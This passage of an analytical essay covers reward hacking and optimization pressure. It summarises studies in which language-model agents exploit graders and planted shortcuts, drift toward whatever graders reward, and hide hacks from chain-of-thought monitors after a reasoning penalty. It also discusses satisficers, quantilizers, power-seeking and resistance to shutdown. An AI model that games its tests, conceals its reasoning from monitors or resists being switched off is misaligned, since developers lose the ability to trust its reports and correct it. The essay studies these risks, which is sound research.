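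Capability can therefore lower or raise the load. If a more capable agent succeeds honestly half the time on the harder task, the share of exploits falls back to 2%. But if it also finds exploits ten times as often, the share returns to 17%.

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, found the same effect of difficulty in games. They gave language models access to a small file system during play and planted shortcuts in it, such as a hidden solution file or source code with an exploitable bug. Because the researchers had planted the shortcuts, a program could detect with certainty when a model used one. They then made three puzzles harder in five stages, for example by allowing fewer guesses in the word game Wordle. For most models and puzzles, cheating rose with every stage.

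They also ranked 12 models on 21 games, comparing how often each model cheated with how often it won when it didn't cheat. This win rate is a cleaner measure of ability than Thaman's success rate because it leaves out wins by cheating. The two rates have a correlation of about 0.33, which drops to 0.08 without the weakest player, Gemma 4 31B. Claude Sonnet 4.6 won most often, at 58.3%, and cheated in 9.5% of its sessions. GLM-5.1 won nearly as often, at 56.9%, but cheated in 25.9%.

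Roth and colleagues told some models that their existence depended on winning, but cheating barely changed, and Claude and Gemini cheated less. Forbidding hacks reduced cheating in every model but did not end it. A sentence in a prompt seems to be a weak form of optimization pressure compared with training, which changes the model itself.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest result in favour of capability. Coding agents were asked to build 30 large pieces of software, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agents can see tests that check each feature separately, but not a second set that checks that the features work together, as the written specification requires. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows one at a time, while a hidden test does both in a single query. The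 paper measures reward hacking as the difference between the pass rates on the two sets.

Every model passed nearly all the visible tests. Models that scored higher on a general knowledge exam passed more of the hidden ones, so their gaps were smaller, though even the strongest had some gap. But a gap can come from cheating or from poor engineering. One agent clearly cheated by writing a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up stored answers to the visible tests. An agent that honestly builds each feature but fails to make them work together also gets a gap. The stronger models' smaller gaps may therefore be partly due to better programming rather than less cheating.

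The benchmark also varies pressure on the same agent by letting it revise its program for more rounds against the visible tests. Extra rounds didn't close the typical gap, and the gap among the worst runs often widened. The way the search picked candidates had a less predictable effect. Keeping the version with the best visible score gave the largest gap for one agent, Codex, but a comparatively small one for another, OpenCode.

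### What agents learn about their graders

Testing finished models reveals how often agents cheat, but the cause is easier to see during training. In experiments by Beigi and colleagues, the smallest model rarely hacked its programming tests, while the larger ones often did. To measure how well the models understood the loopholes, the researchers showed each one a fixed set of programs that passed the flawed tests but failed the proper ones. They asked whether each program solved the task, whether a limited test would accept it, and how it could pass without solving the task. By the end of training, the model with 1.5 billion parameters gave good answers to all three questions for only 10% of the programs, compared with 62% for the model with 7 billion and 78% for the model with 14 billion.

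The size threshold therefore looks like a threshold in understanding, and the order of events within a single training run supports this. By about step 27, the 14-billion-parameter model could judge whether programs were correct. It could predict what the flawed tests would accept by about step 47 and explain exploits by step 103, but it began to hack regularly only at around step 164. When the researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with this understanding, the hack rate fell by 26 percentage points, while accuracy on ordinary programming fell only from 61% to 59%.

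Understanding the loopholes was not enough to make the model use them. At step 180, when the model was hacking 40% of the time, Beigi and colleagues replaced the flawed reward with the correct one. Hacking fell to 6% within 20 steps and then to 3%, but the model's understanding of the exploits hardly changed. Of all these studies, this one probably best separates the effect of reward from that of ability.

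The ability still mattered because it made relapse quick. When the researchers brought the flawed reward back after 80 steps, the model was hacking regularly again within 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. A developer who fixes a bad reward late in training may have a model that behaves well but would quickly start hacking again under another bad reward.

Reinforcement learning can also teach an agent a general tendency to do what its grader rewards. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for hidden misbehaviour, looked for this tendency in saved copies of o3 from early and late in one training run, which aimed at capability and included no safety training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The researchers made two versions of each saved model and trained both on invented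 articles and textbooks. In one version's documents, graders reward a certain coding style and OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite. The other version's documents swap the two preferences. The researchers then compared how often the two versions used the style. In a made-up example, if the version trained to believe that graders reward the style uses it in 80% of its programs and the other version uses it in 30%, the difference is 50 percentage points in favour of the grader's preference.

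The grader's lead tended to grow from the early copies to the late ones. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the difference stayed small and fairly flat. The late copies were also more capable, but if they had only become better at absorbing documents and acting on them, their sensitivity to the other authorities should have grown too.

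The same thing happened with honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a restricted tool, and then can't finish the task without it. Whether the late copy kept its promise depended heavily on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or finished work. This belief made little difference to the early copy. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to two models that Redwood Research had deliberately trained to hack. The grader's lead rose from 33 to 86 points in the model that learned to hack more strongly, and changed far less in the other. The o3 result shows that such a drift can happen, but not how common it is, because it comes from one run of one model.

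### A penalty that reached the reasoning

Reasoning models write out their thinking before they act, and developers often have a second model read it for signs of cheating. This works because agents are often open about cheating. In Thaman's tests, models with visible reasoning explicitly justified 72% of their exploits, usually as a way to save time. Training can make this kind of monitor less effective.

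In October 2026, Google reported that it had mistakenly applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning during one training run (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). According to a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the run, while features of solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from about 11.2% to about 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before.

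Suppose the model committed 100 hacks in some period at the start, and that hacks then increased by 26%, as their telltale features did. The hacks it didn't mention in its reasoning would rise from 11 to 46, and the ones it mentioned would fall from 89 to 80. A developer who relied on the reasoning alone would see hacking fall by 10% when it had risen by 26%.

The run was small and wasn't part of any production model, but it fits earlier findings. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) had warned that penalizing "bad thoughts" leads models to hide their intentions while most of the misbehavior continues. Even without such a penalty, reinforcement learning can produce hacks that a model's reasoning doesn't reveal. In *Verbalize Chain of Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues trained models on questions where a hint pointed to a wrong answer that earned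 high reward. By the end, 88% of the responses were undisclosed hacks. When they first trained the model to disclose a hint's influence, the figure was 6%, although the model still used the hints.

Optimization pressure can therefore reduce a safety margin in two ways, since a flawed reward adds load and a penalty on the model's reasoning weakens the monitor. Neither effect requires a more capable model. Google's stated policy is to avoid training directly against its monitors. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this policy with approval (thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*) but suspects that indirect pressure may be making the reasoning harder to monitor anyway.

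### Why ability and reinforcement learning usually rise together

Much of the recent progress in AI comes from reinforcement learning (RL) on tasks whose results a program can check, such as whether code passes its tests or whether the answer to a math problem is right. Højmark and colleagues write, "Every frontier lab is scaling RL". The same training that teaches an agent to fix bugs also rewards it for anything else that makes the tests pass. If some of the tests are faulty, this training makes the agent more skilled and also gives it more practice at cheating.

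This makes most observations of real systems ambiguous. OpenAI reported in 2025 that its more capable reasoning models had become increasingly good at exploiting flawed rewards. Those models had also had more reinforcement learning, so the report supports both explanations equally. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, point out that most known cases were discovered after the fact in leading companies' systems, where controlled study is impractical.

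Anthropic has run something close to a controlled test on a strong model. Richard Qi and colleagues at the company trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* reports that the resulting model, known as Hacker Opus, cheats readily on graded tasks, including a replica of the conditions in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. On tasks with no hacking, benchmarks or grading, it behaved no worse than the regular model, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet. The researchers could get it to do such things only by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader visible.

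The regular model was also trained with reinforcement learning, so the important difference between the two models is probably the quality of the tasks. This suggests that if developers repair or discard the tasks that reward cheating, reinforcement learning can keep adding skill while putting much less pressure on safety margins.

Closing known loopholes can reduce exploits with little effect on how many tasks agents solve. When Thaman moved the grader's files out of reach, randomized some intermediate outputs and tightened the checks, exploits fell from 6.5% of runs to 0.8%. The share of tasks solved fell only from 83.2% to 82.8%, so the agents had mostly been able to do the work without exploits. The experiment tested already trained models in the changed environment and didn't train any models there. Thaman expects diminishing returns from such repairs, since more capable models may find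 subtler exploits than the repairs were designed to stop.

### Late-2026 models

All the models in Thaman's table are now old. Gray Swan (2026), an AI security company, published a newer comparison on 1 December. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that in Gray Swan's reward hacking test, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time across 25 scenarios, the lowest rate of any model, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 cheated 4.1% of the time. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives much higher rates for xAI's Grok 4.7 (50.9%) and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%).

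GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are among the most capable models anyone can use, so a more capable model doesn't necessarily cheat more. OpenAI's successive models show the same thing within one company. In a simulation OpenAI ran on more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The company credits changes ranging from its pretraining data to how it grades reinforcement learning, but it made several of them at once, so it's unclear from the figures which one worked.

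The low rates are only limited reassurance. Agents meet loopholes constantly, and at 0.8% per opportunity, an agent that meets 100 independent opportunities has a 55% chance of using at least one. An agent that has learned to do whatever its grader rewards may also get a low rate just because it treats the test as one that grades honesty.

People also give more capable agents harder work, which a fixed test doesn't reflect. On SpecBench's projects of under 10,000 lines, the largest gap between pass rates on visible and hidden tests was 21 percentage points. On projects of more than 25,000 lines it reached 100, where a program passed every visible test and none of the hidden ones. If tasks get harder as fast as agents improve, solving them honestly stays as hard for the agents as before, and the exploit rate may not fall even though each new model does better than the last on the old tasks.

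## Does a goal that can be fully met stop the load from growing?

Most of the agents described so far could always gain something by scoring higher. An agent that stops at a good enough result need not apply more pressure as it becomes more capable, so the load on its safeguards might stay flat.

The economist Herbert Simon called this way of choosing satisficing. A satisficer sets an aspiration level, the lowest result that counts as satisfactory, and stops searching once an option reaches it. Simon developed the idea in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) to describe people, who can't compare every alternative. *Satisficing Behavior*, an encyclopedia entry, explains that he also applied it to games, where a player needs a good move but not the best one. The idea appeals in AI safety because an agent that stops at "enough" might leave the rest of the world alone.

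### Three designs that go by one name

People use "satisficer" for at least three designs, which behave very differently. Let *U* be the proxy score.

- A threshold rule accepts any plan whose expected score, E[*U*], is at least *t*. This is the closest to what Simon meant.
- A capped utility stops rising at some level *c*, and the agent maximizes E[min(*U*, *c*)].
- A target-probability agent maximizes P(*U* ≥ *t*), its chance of reaching the target.

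Suppose an agent makes paperclips, and the threshold, the cap and the target are all 10. The plans below are invented.

| Plan | Expected clips | Expected clips, capped at 10 | Chance of at least 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Make 12 and stop (88% chance of success, otherwise none) | 10.6 | 8.8 | 88% |
| Make 12, then guard and recount them indefinitely (99.99%) | 12.0 | 9.999 | 99.99% |
| Take a 2% chance of getting 1,000 | 20 | 0.2 | 2% |
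| Make 9 for certain | 9 | 9 | 0% |

The threshold rule accepts every plan except making 9. The capped-utility agent and the target-probability agent both choose to guard and recount the clips indefinitely. If guarding were impossible, the capped-utility agent would make 9 for certain, while the target-probability agent would try to make 12, because 9 clips are worth nothing to it.

Both agents recount endlessly because they value certainty and their designs cap the score without limiting the effort spent on securing it. If the capped-utility agent is 90% sure that it has its ten clips and would otherwise have none, its expected score is 9. If each further check cuts the remaining doubt to a tenth, the first check adds 0.9 to the expected score, the next 0.09 and the one after that 0.009. The gains shrink but never reach zero, so an agent that values nothing else always has a reason to keep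 checking, and perhaps to acquire better instruments, guards and spare factories. A more capable agent makes the problem worse because it can find more ways to remove small doubts.

A penalty for effort can set that ceiling. If the penalty is equivalent to 0.05 clips per check, the agent stops after two checks, because a third would gain it only 0.009. But the penalty has to cover every kind of effort, including work the agent delegates to other programs.

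Under the threshold rule, the agent doesn't seek certainty, but it accepts the 2% chance of 1,000 clips, which will almost certainly leave it with none. The threshold also doesn't determine which acceptable plan the agent takes. The agent might take the first one it finds or draw one at random. If it always takes the quickest, it is maximizing speed. Most of the arguments about satisficers depend on an unstated assumption about how the agent chooses among acceptable plans.

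### A threshold for the coding agent

The coding agent in the earlier three-outcome example can write an ordinary program (proxy score 1, true value 1), write a good one (2 and 2) or alter the scoring script (3 and −10). Give the more capable version a threshold of 2, and let it produce programs from its base distribution until one passes. This takes ten tries on average, since 9.9% of its tries are good programs and 0.1% are exploits. Among the results it accepts, 1% are exploits, so the expected true value is

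0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × (−10) = 1.88.

The same agent had an expected true value of −5.05 under the Boltzmann rule at *k* = 5.

The satisficer does better because an exploit's extra point earns no credit under the threshold, so good programs outnumber exploits by 99 to 1 after the selection, as they did before it. Staying close to the base distribution doesn't explain the result. Accepting only the top 10% of outcomes moves the satisficer ln 10, or 2.30 nats, from that distribution, while the Boltzmann rule had already brought the expected true value down to −0.67 after 1.96 nats.

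Greater ability can change that ratio in either direction.

| Change in ability | Base chance, good | Base chance, exploit | Exploits among accepted results | True value, threshold 2 | True value, Boltzmann *k* = 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.099 | 0.001 | 1% | 1.88 | −5.05 |
| Exploits easier to find | 0.099 | 0.05 | 34% | −2.03 | −9.83 |
| Good programs easier to write | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.2% | 1.98 | −0.74 |

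The load on a satisficer therefore depends on whether greater ability raises the chance of finding exploits more than the chance of finding honest solutions. If both become five times as likely, the share of exploits stays at 1% and the load is flat. Once that share passes 1 in 12, the agent does worse on average than if it had submitted an ordinary program. In the case where exploits become easier to find, the agent moves 1.90 nats, less than before, so the damage comes from greater ability and not from added pressure.

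These figures assume that the agent chooses among acceptable outcomes in proportion to their base probabilities. If it chose evenly between the two kinds of acceptable outcome, it would alter the script half the time, and the expected true value would be −4.

### When honest work can't reach the threshold

In this example, only the exploit meets a threshold of 3. The less capable agent never finds the exploit, so it would search forever. The more capable one would find it after about a thousand tries and stop there, with a true value of −10.

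A modest threshold can have nearly the same effect when honest success is rare, as on the harder tasks in the Reward Hacking Benchmark. If only 1 in 10,000 tries produces a good program and 1 in 1,000 still produces an exploit, 91% of the accepted results are exploits and the expected true value is −8.91.

Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, analyse what a simple satisficer does when its aspiration level is out of reach. Their agent repeatedly picks one of several options with unknown payoffs, much like a gambler facing a row of slot machines. It values each option at

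(share of past tries) × (average payoff − aspiration level)

and picks the highest. Suppose two machines both pay out half the time, and the agent has spent 80% of its tries on one of them. With an aspiration level of 0.4, the familiar machine is worth 0.08 and the neglected one 0.02, so the agent stays where it is. With a level of 0.9, the values are −0.32 and −0.08, so it switches to the neglected machine. When that machine has had its share of tries, the other looks better again, and the search never settles.

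In their simulations, adjusting the aspiration level to fit the evidence reduced the agent's losses. But the direction of the adjustment matters for safety, because a rule that also raised the level after every success would gradually return the agent to maximizing.

Something similar can happen in language models. *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* (Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta) quotes a 2026 Anthropic study, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, in which repeated failure on software tests led a model to devise a way to cheat. A pattern of internal activity that the Anthropic researchers associate with desperation helped cause the cheating.

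Developers can lower the threshold or limit the effort. Suppose the coding agent may try at most 20 programs and hands in an ordinary one if none passes. On the hard task it then cheats only 2% of the time, and its expected true value is 0.78 instead of −8.91. On the original task the limit lowers the value only slightly, from 1.88 to 1.77. But a fixed limit becomes less effective as ability grows. If the agent's base chance of finding the exploit rises to 5%, it cheats on the hard task 64% of the time, even with only 20 tries. A quantilizer, which accepts a fixed fraction of the base distribution instead of a fixed score, at least avoids the endless search that too high a threshold can cause.

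Some tasks, unlike "increase sales", have a natural stopping point. Once an agent has converted a folder of files or booked a train, doing more adds nothing. A threshold suits these tasks well because the task determines where to set it and an agent can usually reach it honestly. But people can lose that advantage by raising the threshold as agents improve, just as they can by setting harder tasks.

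### Becoming a maximizer, or building one

A satisficer with a reachable threshold may not stay a satisficer. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, argued this in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011). A maximizer of *U* achieves at least as much expected *U* as an otherwise identical satisficer, because the satisficer sometimes settles for a worse option. So if a satisficer could reach its threshold through some complicated plan, it could also reach it by turning itself into a maximizer that carries out the plan. For a system that can rewrite its own code, that may be the easier route. Armstrong concludes that designers should assume satisficers are as dangerous as maximizers unless they can rule out every variant of this move.

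A commenter on the essay described a case where a satisficer can succeed only by becoming a maximizer. Sally, whose threshold is 9 paperclips, enters a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 clips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, which she can turn down to get 10. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so her expected winnings are 8.5, below her threshold. If she first turns herself into a maximizer, she will turn down the 9 and get 10, so her expected winnings are exactly 9.

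Another reader replied that Sally doesn't need to rewrite herself if she can choose a whole strategy in advance, including turning down the 9. Even then, she acts like a maximizer throughout the game. But her threshold of 9 is the most anyone can expect to win in the game, so it leaves no room for a worse strategy. With a threshold of 8.5, she could stay as she was.

Where there is slack, Armstrong's argument shows only that conversion is one acceptable plan among many, not that a satisficer would favour it. Suppose the coding agent can also convert itself into a maximizer and expects that to score above 2, but the base probability of conversion is one in a million. A threshold of 2 makes every acceptable outcome about ten times as likely, so the chance of conversion rises to about one in 100,000. If the base probability is instead one in ten, conversion makes up half of what the agent accepts.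 Armstrong's conclusion therefore assumes that conversion comes easily to the agent, which probably becomes more plausible as systems get better at writing and improving AI software.

A ban on self-modification isn't enough, because a satisficer could build a separate maximizer, or a simple machine that copies itself and makes clips without end, and either would keep running after the satisficer had met its own goal. Roland Pihlakas, an independent researcher, disputes part of this in a discussion under *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential*, arguing that building such a helper takes resources and that the builder stays responsible for whatever it does. A threshold on the number of clips accounts for neither, so a designer would have to add both to the goal.

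Other repairs also have problems. One commenter on Armstrong's essay proposed a utility of 1 if the expected number of clips is between 8 and 11, and 0 otherwise, so that a runaway maximizer would reduce the utility to 0. Armstrong answered that this is still a maximizer, with a bounded utility. He had also tried to define an agent that must keep its expected score above the threshold in future. That agent could comply by blinding itself or switching itself off as soon as it reached the threshold, since no later information could then lower its estimate.

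A satisficer might also hold back because grabbing power provokes resistance, while modest requests usually succeed. This is a real reason for restraint while people can still defeat the agent, but it weakens as the agent becomes more capable, so it can't keep the load flat indefinitely.

### Do satisficers tend to seek power?

Alexander Turner and Prasad Tadepalli raise an objection that applies even if the agent remains a satisficer. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), they consider how an agent would behave if its values were shuffled among the possible outcomes. Suppose there are three outcomes, one in which the agent lets people switch it off and two that it can reach only by staying on. Suppose also that the outcomes have the values 10, 5 and 0, in each of the six possible orders, and that the agent picks at random between the two worth at least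 3.

In two of the six orders, being switched off is worth 0, so the agent always stays on. In the other four, one acceptable outcome requires staying on and the other is being switched off, so it stays on half the time. No order makes it favour being switched off. Averaged over all six, it stays on two-thirds of the time, as often as a maximizer would. If 99 outcomes required staying on and one did not, the average would be 99%.

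Turner and Tadepalli prove tendencies of this kind for satisficers, maximizers, agents that follow the Boltzmann rule and even agents that pick the worst outcome. The result comes from how many outcomes lie on each side, so lowering a satisficer's threshold wouldn't remove it. If the count were a good guide to real systems, a system's reach would add to the load however gently it pursued its goal.

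The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that counting states is a good guide to how agents will behave. His paper *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) responds to an earlier theorem about maximizers by Turner and colleagues, but he expects many of his points to apply to its extensions. He imagines replacing the single switched-off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can never leave. If Dreamland had 98 states in the example above, alongside the two active outcomes, the same reasoning would predict that the agent goes there 98% of the time. If that prediction is right, the danger has an easy fix. If it is wrong, because a sophisticated agent would treat all the sheep-counting states as much the same, then the number of states is a poor basis for predicting that agents will resist being switched off.

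Thorstad also points out that an agent acts on the values it has, not on shuffled versions of them. The shuffled versions matter only if training could easily have produced them. Even an agent that seeks power may not seek much of it. Most people want money, but few would rob a bank for it, and fewer want to rule the world.

Another reason for doubt is that the proof treats the outcomes symmetrically. A satisficer that starts from a language model's usual behaviour doesn't choose evenly among the outcomes that meet the threshold. If complying with a shutdown request is far more common in its base distribution than resisting one, and both meet the threshold, compliance stays far more common after the threshold is applied. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem still shows that a threshold isn't safe for every goal and every set of starting habits.

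### Language models told to hold a target

All these arguments assume an agent that follows its decision rule. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Sruthi Kuriakose (2025) tested whether language models can keep to a bounded goal at all. Their main task was based on homeostasis, the process by which a living body keeps quantities such as temperature within limits. At each step, the model chose how much to consume to hold a level at its target, while random changes pushed the level up or down. The model received its reward as written feedback, and the reward fell whether the level was too high or too low. Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini each did ten trials of 100 steps.

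Both models mostly kept a single level on target. With two independent targets, they often started well but then failed, usually by driving one level far too high. In one trial, GPT-4o mini kept both levels close to target for about 40 steps, then began to overconsume and finished 227 units above one target. In another, it raised its consumption by 5 units at nearly every step, from 15 at step 31 to 325 at step 99, and finished 10,978 units above one target and 3 above the other.

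The model was not maximizing its reward, which penalized the excess, although its behaviour looks like runaway maximizing. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that models may copy the pattern of their own recent actions instead of following the instructions, which fits the steady rise of 5 units per step well. They also suggest that models fall back on a habit of unbounded maximizing learned in training. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. A later abstract of *BioBlue* favours the copying of recent actions but leaves open why the failures appear only when there are several objectives.

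In a related test with no target to maintain, the models divided ten units per step between two goals. Both goals had diminishing returns, so a balanced split earned the most. In one trial, Claude 3.5 Haiku put all ten units into the same goal from step 11 onward and finished with totals of 1,076 and 154. An explicit hint to balance the goals helped considerably but did not prevent every failure.

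Pihlakas and Kuriakose wonder whether the cause is training that adds up scores. When scores are added, a 10–0 split between two goals is worth as much as 5–5. If each goal counts by its square root, 5–5 is worth 4.47 and 10–0 only 3.16, so neglecting a goal lowers the total. *Research agenda for training aligned AIs* proposes training models with such diminishing returns and with target ranges, instead of scores that reward more without limit. A target range doesn't solve the problem of certainty, because an agent that maximizes its time within the range still gains from guarding against ever smaller disturbances.

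BioBlue is weak evidence about today's systems. Both models are small and old, some trials went well to the end, and the paper presents selected failures instead of failure rates. Greater ability may help with this kind of restraint. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) put language models in charge of a shared fishery. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 kept the fish stock alive for all 12 simulated months. GPT-4o mini and many other small models typically took more than 70% of the fish in their first harvest, and the stock collapsed within a month or two. The larger models also had different training, so the comparison doesn't isolate ability, but it gives no sign that more capable models show less restraint.

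## Does limiting how hard a proxy is pursued stop the load from growing?

If a satisficer cannot reach its threshold honestly, it keeps searching until it finds an exploit. A quantilizer avoids this because it has no score to reach. Jessica Taylor of MIRI proposed the design in 2015. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of an AI system that is told to make money on the stock market and ignores whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer might instead pick at random from the best tenth of ordinary trading strategies, few of which cause crashes.

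### How a quantilizer limits harm

A quantilizer chooses an action in four steps.

1. It starts from a base distribution of actions, such as what skilled people do in the same situation.
2. It ranks the actions by expected proxy score.
3. It keeps the highest-ranked actions that together make up a fraction *q* of the base probability, and discards the rest.
4. It draws one of the remaining actions at random, in proportion to their base probabilities.

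At *q* = 1, a quantilizer imitates the base distribution. As *q* approaches zero, it becomes a maximizer restricted to actions that the base distribution contains.

Let *p*(*a*) be the base probability of action *a*, and *Q*(*a*) the probability that the quantilizer takes it. The quantilizer either discards an action or divides its probability by *q*, so *Q*(*a*) is never more than *p*(*a*)/*q*. Let *h*(*a*) be the harm the action does, which is zero or more. Multiplying by the harm and adding up over all actions gives

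Σ *Q*(*a*) *h*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) × Σ *p*(*a*) *h*(*a*).

Expected harm is therefore at most 1/*q* times what the base distribution would cause. The proxy affects only which actions are kept, so the bound holds even if it ranks the most harmful actions first. If people doing a job would cause a disaster in one decision in a million, a quantilizer that copies them with *q* = 0.1 would cause one in at most one decision in 100,000.

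Taylor also proved that no other rule offers a better guarantee, as *when to use quantilization* explains. If a rule makes some action more than 1/*q* times as likely as before, and all the harm lies in that action, expected harm grows by more than a factor of 1/*q*. Among the rules that cap every action's increase at this factor, the quantilizer earns the highest expected proxy score because it gives the top-ranked actions as much probability as the cap allows.

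For the coding agent from the earlier examples, an ordinary program has a true value of 1, a good program has 2, and an exploit has −10. The table compares a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 to the satisficer with a threshold of 2.

| Case | Base chance, good | Base chance, exploit | Exploits chosen, *q* = 0.1 | True value, *q* = 0.1 | True value, satisficer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original task | 0.099 | 0.001 | 1% | 1.88 | 1.88 |
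| Exploits easier to find | 0.099 | 0.05 | 50% | −4.00 | −2.03 |
| Good programs easier to write | 0.5 | 0.001 | 1% | 1.88 | 1.98 |
| Honest success very rare | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 1% | 0.89 | −8.91 |

The quantilizer does far better than the satisficer when honest success is rare, because it fills most of its top tenth with ordinary programs and doesn't search any further. It does worse when exploits are common, because it ranks exploits above good programs and so keeps every one, while the satisficer treats the two as equally acceptable. If exploits made up a tenth or more of the base distribution, the quantilizer would choose only exploits.

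The choice of *q* matters just as much, because a quantilizer can still overoptimize if *q* is too small. On the original task, the true value is 1.09 at *q* = 1, rises to 1.88 at 0.1, then falls to 0.80 at 0.01 and −10 at 0.001.

### A guarantee tied to the base distribution

The bound does not depend on how capable the agent is. An agent that predicted every action's score perfectly would still draw from the same top tenth, and exploits would still be at most ten times as common as in the base distribution. If that distribution stays fixed, capability can grow without raising the limit on expected harm.

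The base distribution stays fixed only if the designer keeps it fixed. If it is a language model's own output, it changes with the model, and a more capable model may write exploits more often before anyone applies pressure. In the table, the chance of an exploit rises from 1% to 50% with no change in *q*, because the same factor of ten multiplies a larger number.

A designer could use records of human work, or an older model's output, as a permanent base. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking an apple from a large heap that contains one rotten one, which is very likely safe, but asks where a trusted distribution would come from. A fixed base also limits what the agent can achieve. If people produce a brilliant result once in a million tries, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 produces it at most once in 100,000. Producing it reliably requires a *q* of about one in a million,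 which raises the bound on harm to a million times the base level.

The bound covers a single choice, so it weakens if the agent quantilizes each of many choices separately. Suppose an exploit takes six steps, and at each step the base distribution takes the required action one time in ten. The whole sequence has a base probability of one in a million. If the required action scores highest at every step, an agent that applies *q* = 0.1 to each step carries out the exploit with certainty. An agent that ranks complete six-step plans and applies *q* = 0.1 once carries it out with a probability of at most one in 100,000. Ranking complete plans is much harder, because there are many more plans than single actions and the agent has to predict where each plan leads.

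Quantilizing also assumes that the proxy leaves out harms more than benefits. *when to use quantilization* gives a reason to expect the harms to be rare: teachers may forget to penalize some mistakes, but they are less likely to forget the ones they often make themselves. Hidden benefits can still make the guarantee worthless. Suppose half of people's ordinary actions do 1,000 units of hidden good and the other half do 1,000 units of hidden harm, so the average action has no net hidden effect. If the top tenth by proxy score all come from the harmful half, a quantilizer that picks from them does 1,000 units of harm per action. The guarantee allows this because it only limits harm to 5,000 units, ten times the average harm of 500 before subtracting benefits. Only plain imitation has a guarantee when hidden effects can be arbitrarily large in both directions, and maximizing may be the better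 choice when no hidden loss can exceed some modest amount. The essay leaves open whether any important real task falls between these cases.

### Penalties for moving too far

Developers mostly use simpler limits, such as the KL penalty in RLHF, which subtracts from the proxy score in proportion to the model's distance from the original. They may also stop training early, which has a similar effect because training gradually moves a model away from its starting point.

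Both methods limit an average, whereas a quantilizer limits how much more likely each action can become. With *q* = 0.1, a quantilizer moves 2.30 nats from its base distribution and can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million exploit to at most one in 100,000. If only the total of 2.30 nats is limited, a model can raise that probability to about 20%. In the original coding task, the quantilizer had an expected true value of 1.88. The Boltzmann rule, which is the ideal result of a KL penalty, reached only about 1.17 at its best setting.

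*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that a KL penalty can fail completely if the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed. Wealth is heavy-tailed, so if two strangers own a billion dollars between them, one of them probably owns nearly all of it. Height is light-tailed, so if two strangers' combined height is unusually large, both are probably tall. Formally, the errors are heavy-tailed if the chance of an error larger than *t* shrinks more slowly than e^(−*at*) for every positive *a*.

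The tail of the proxy's error distribution matters because a model can earn a high average score from very rare, enormous errors in its favor. Suppose the chance that the proxy overrates an answer by at least *t* points is 1/*t*². Errors of 1,000 points or more then occur once in a million answers. If training raises their frequency to 1%, the average score rises by at least about 10 points, while the KL divergence from the original model is only 0.08 nats. Training can get the same gain from errors of a million points by raising their frequency from one in a trillion to one in 100,000, which takes 0.00015 nats. The KL penalty for a given gain therefore shrinks as the errors get rarer and larger. With a light tail, where the chance is e^(−*t*), the same 10-point gain requires about 10 nats whether the errors are 1,000 points or a million.

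The model in the heavy-tailed example gives its original answers 99,999 times out of 100,000, so its real quality hardly changes while its proxy score climbs. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, although in their theorem the true value only returns to where it started. The result is more alarming if the harm from exploits is heavy-tailed, because a model could then move a tiny KL distance and still enormously increase expected harm.

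If a proxy's errors are light-tailed and unrelated to an answer's true quality, weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit. But errors usually are related to quality. Kwa and colleagues describe a proxy that is accurate for very good and very bad answers and noisy for middling ones. It is right on average at every level of quality, yet nearly all the highest scores go to middling answers, so true quality levels off as the penalty weakens.

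They also tested two reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, for heavy tails. Most of the score distributions appeared light-tailed. A search for inputs that the larger model scored too highly found none worth exploiting. Using the best one 1% of the time would take 13.35 nats and raise the average score by about 0.026. This suggests that the overoptimization Gao and colleagues measured came from errors related to quality rather than heavy tails. But both models are small and old, and the search covered a tiny part of the possible inputs.

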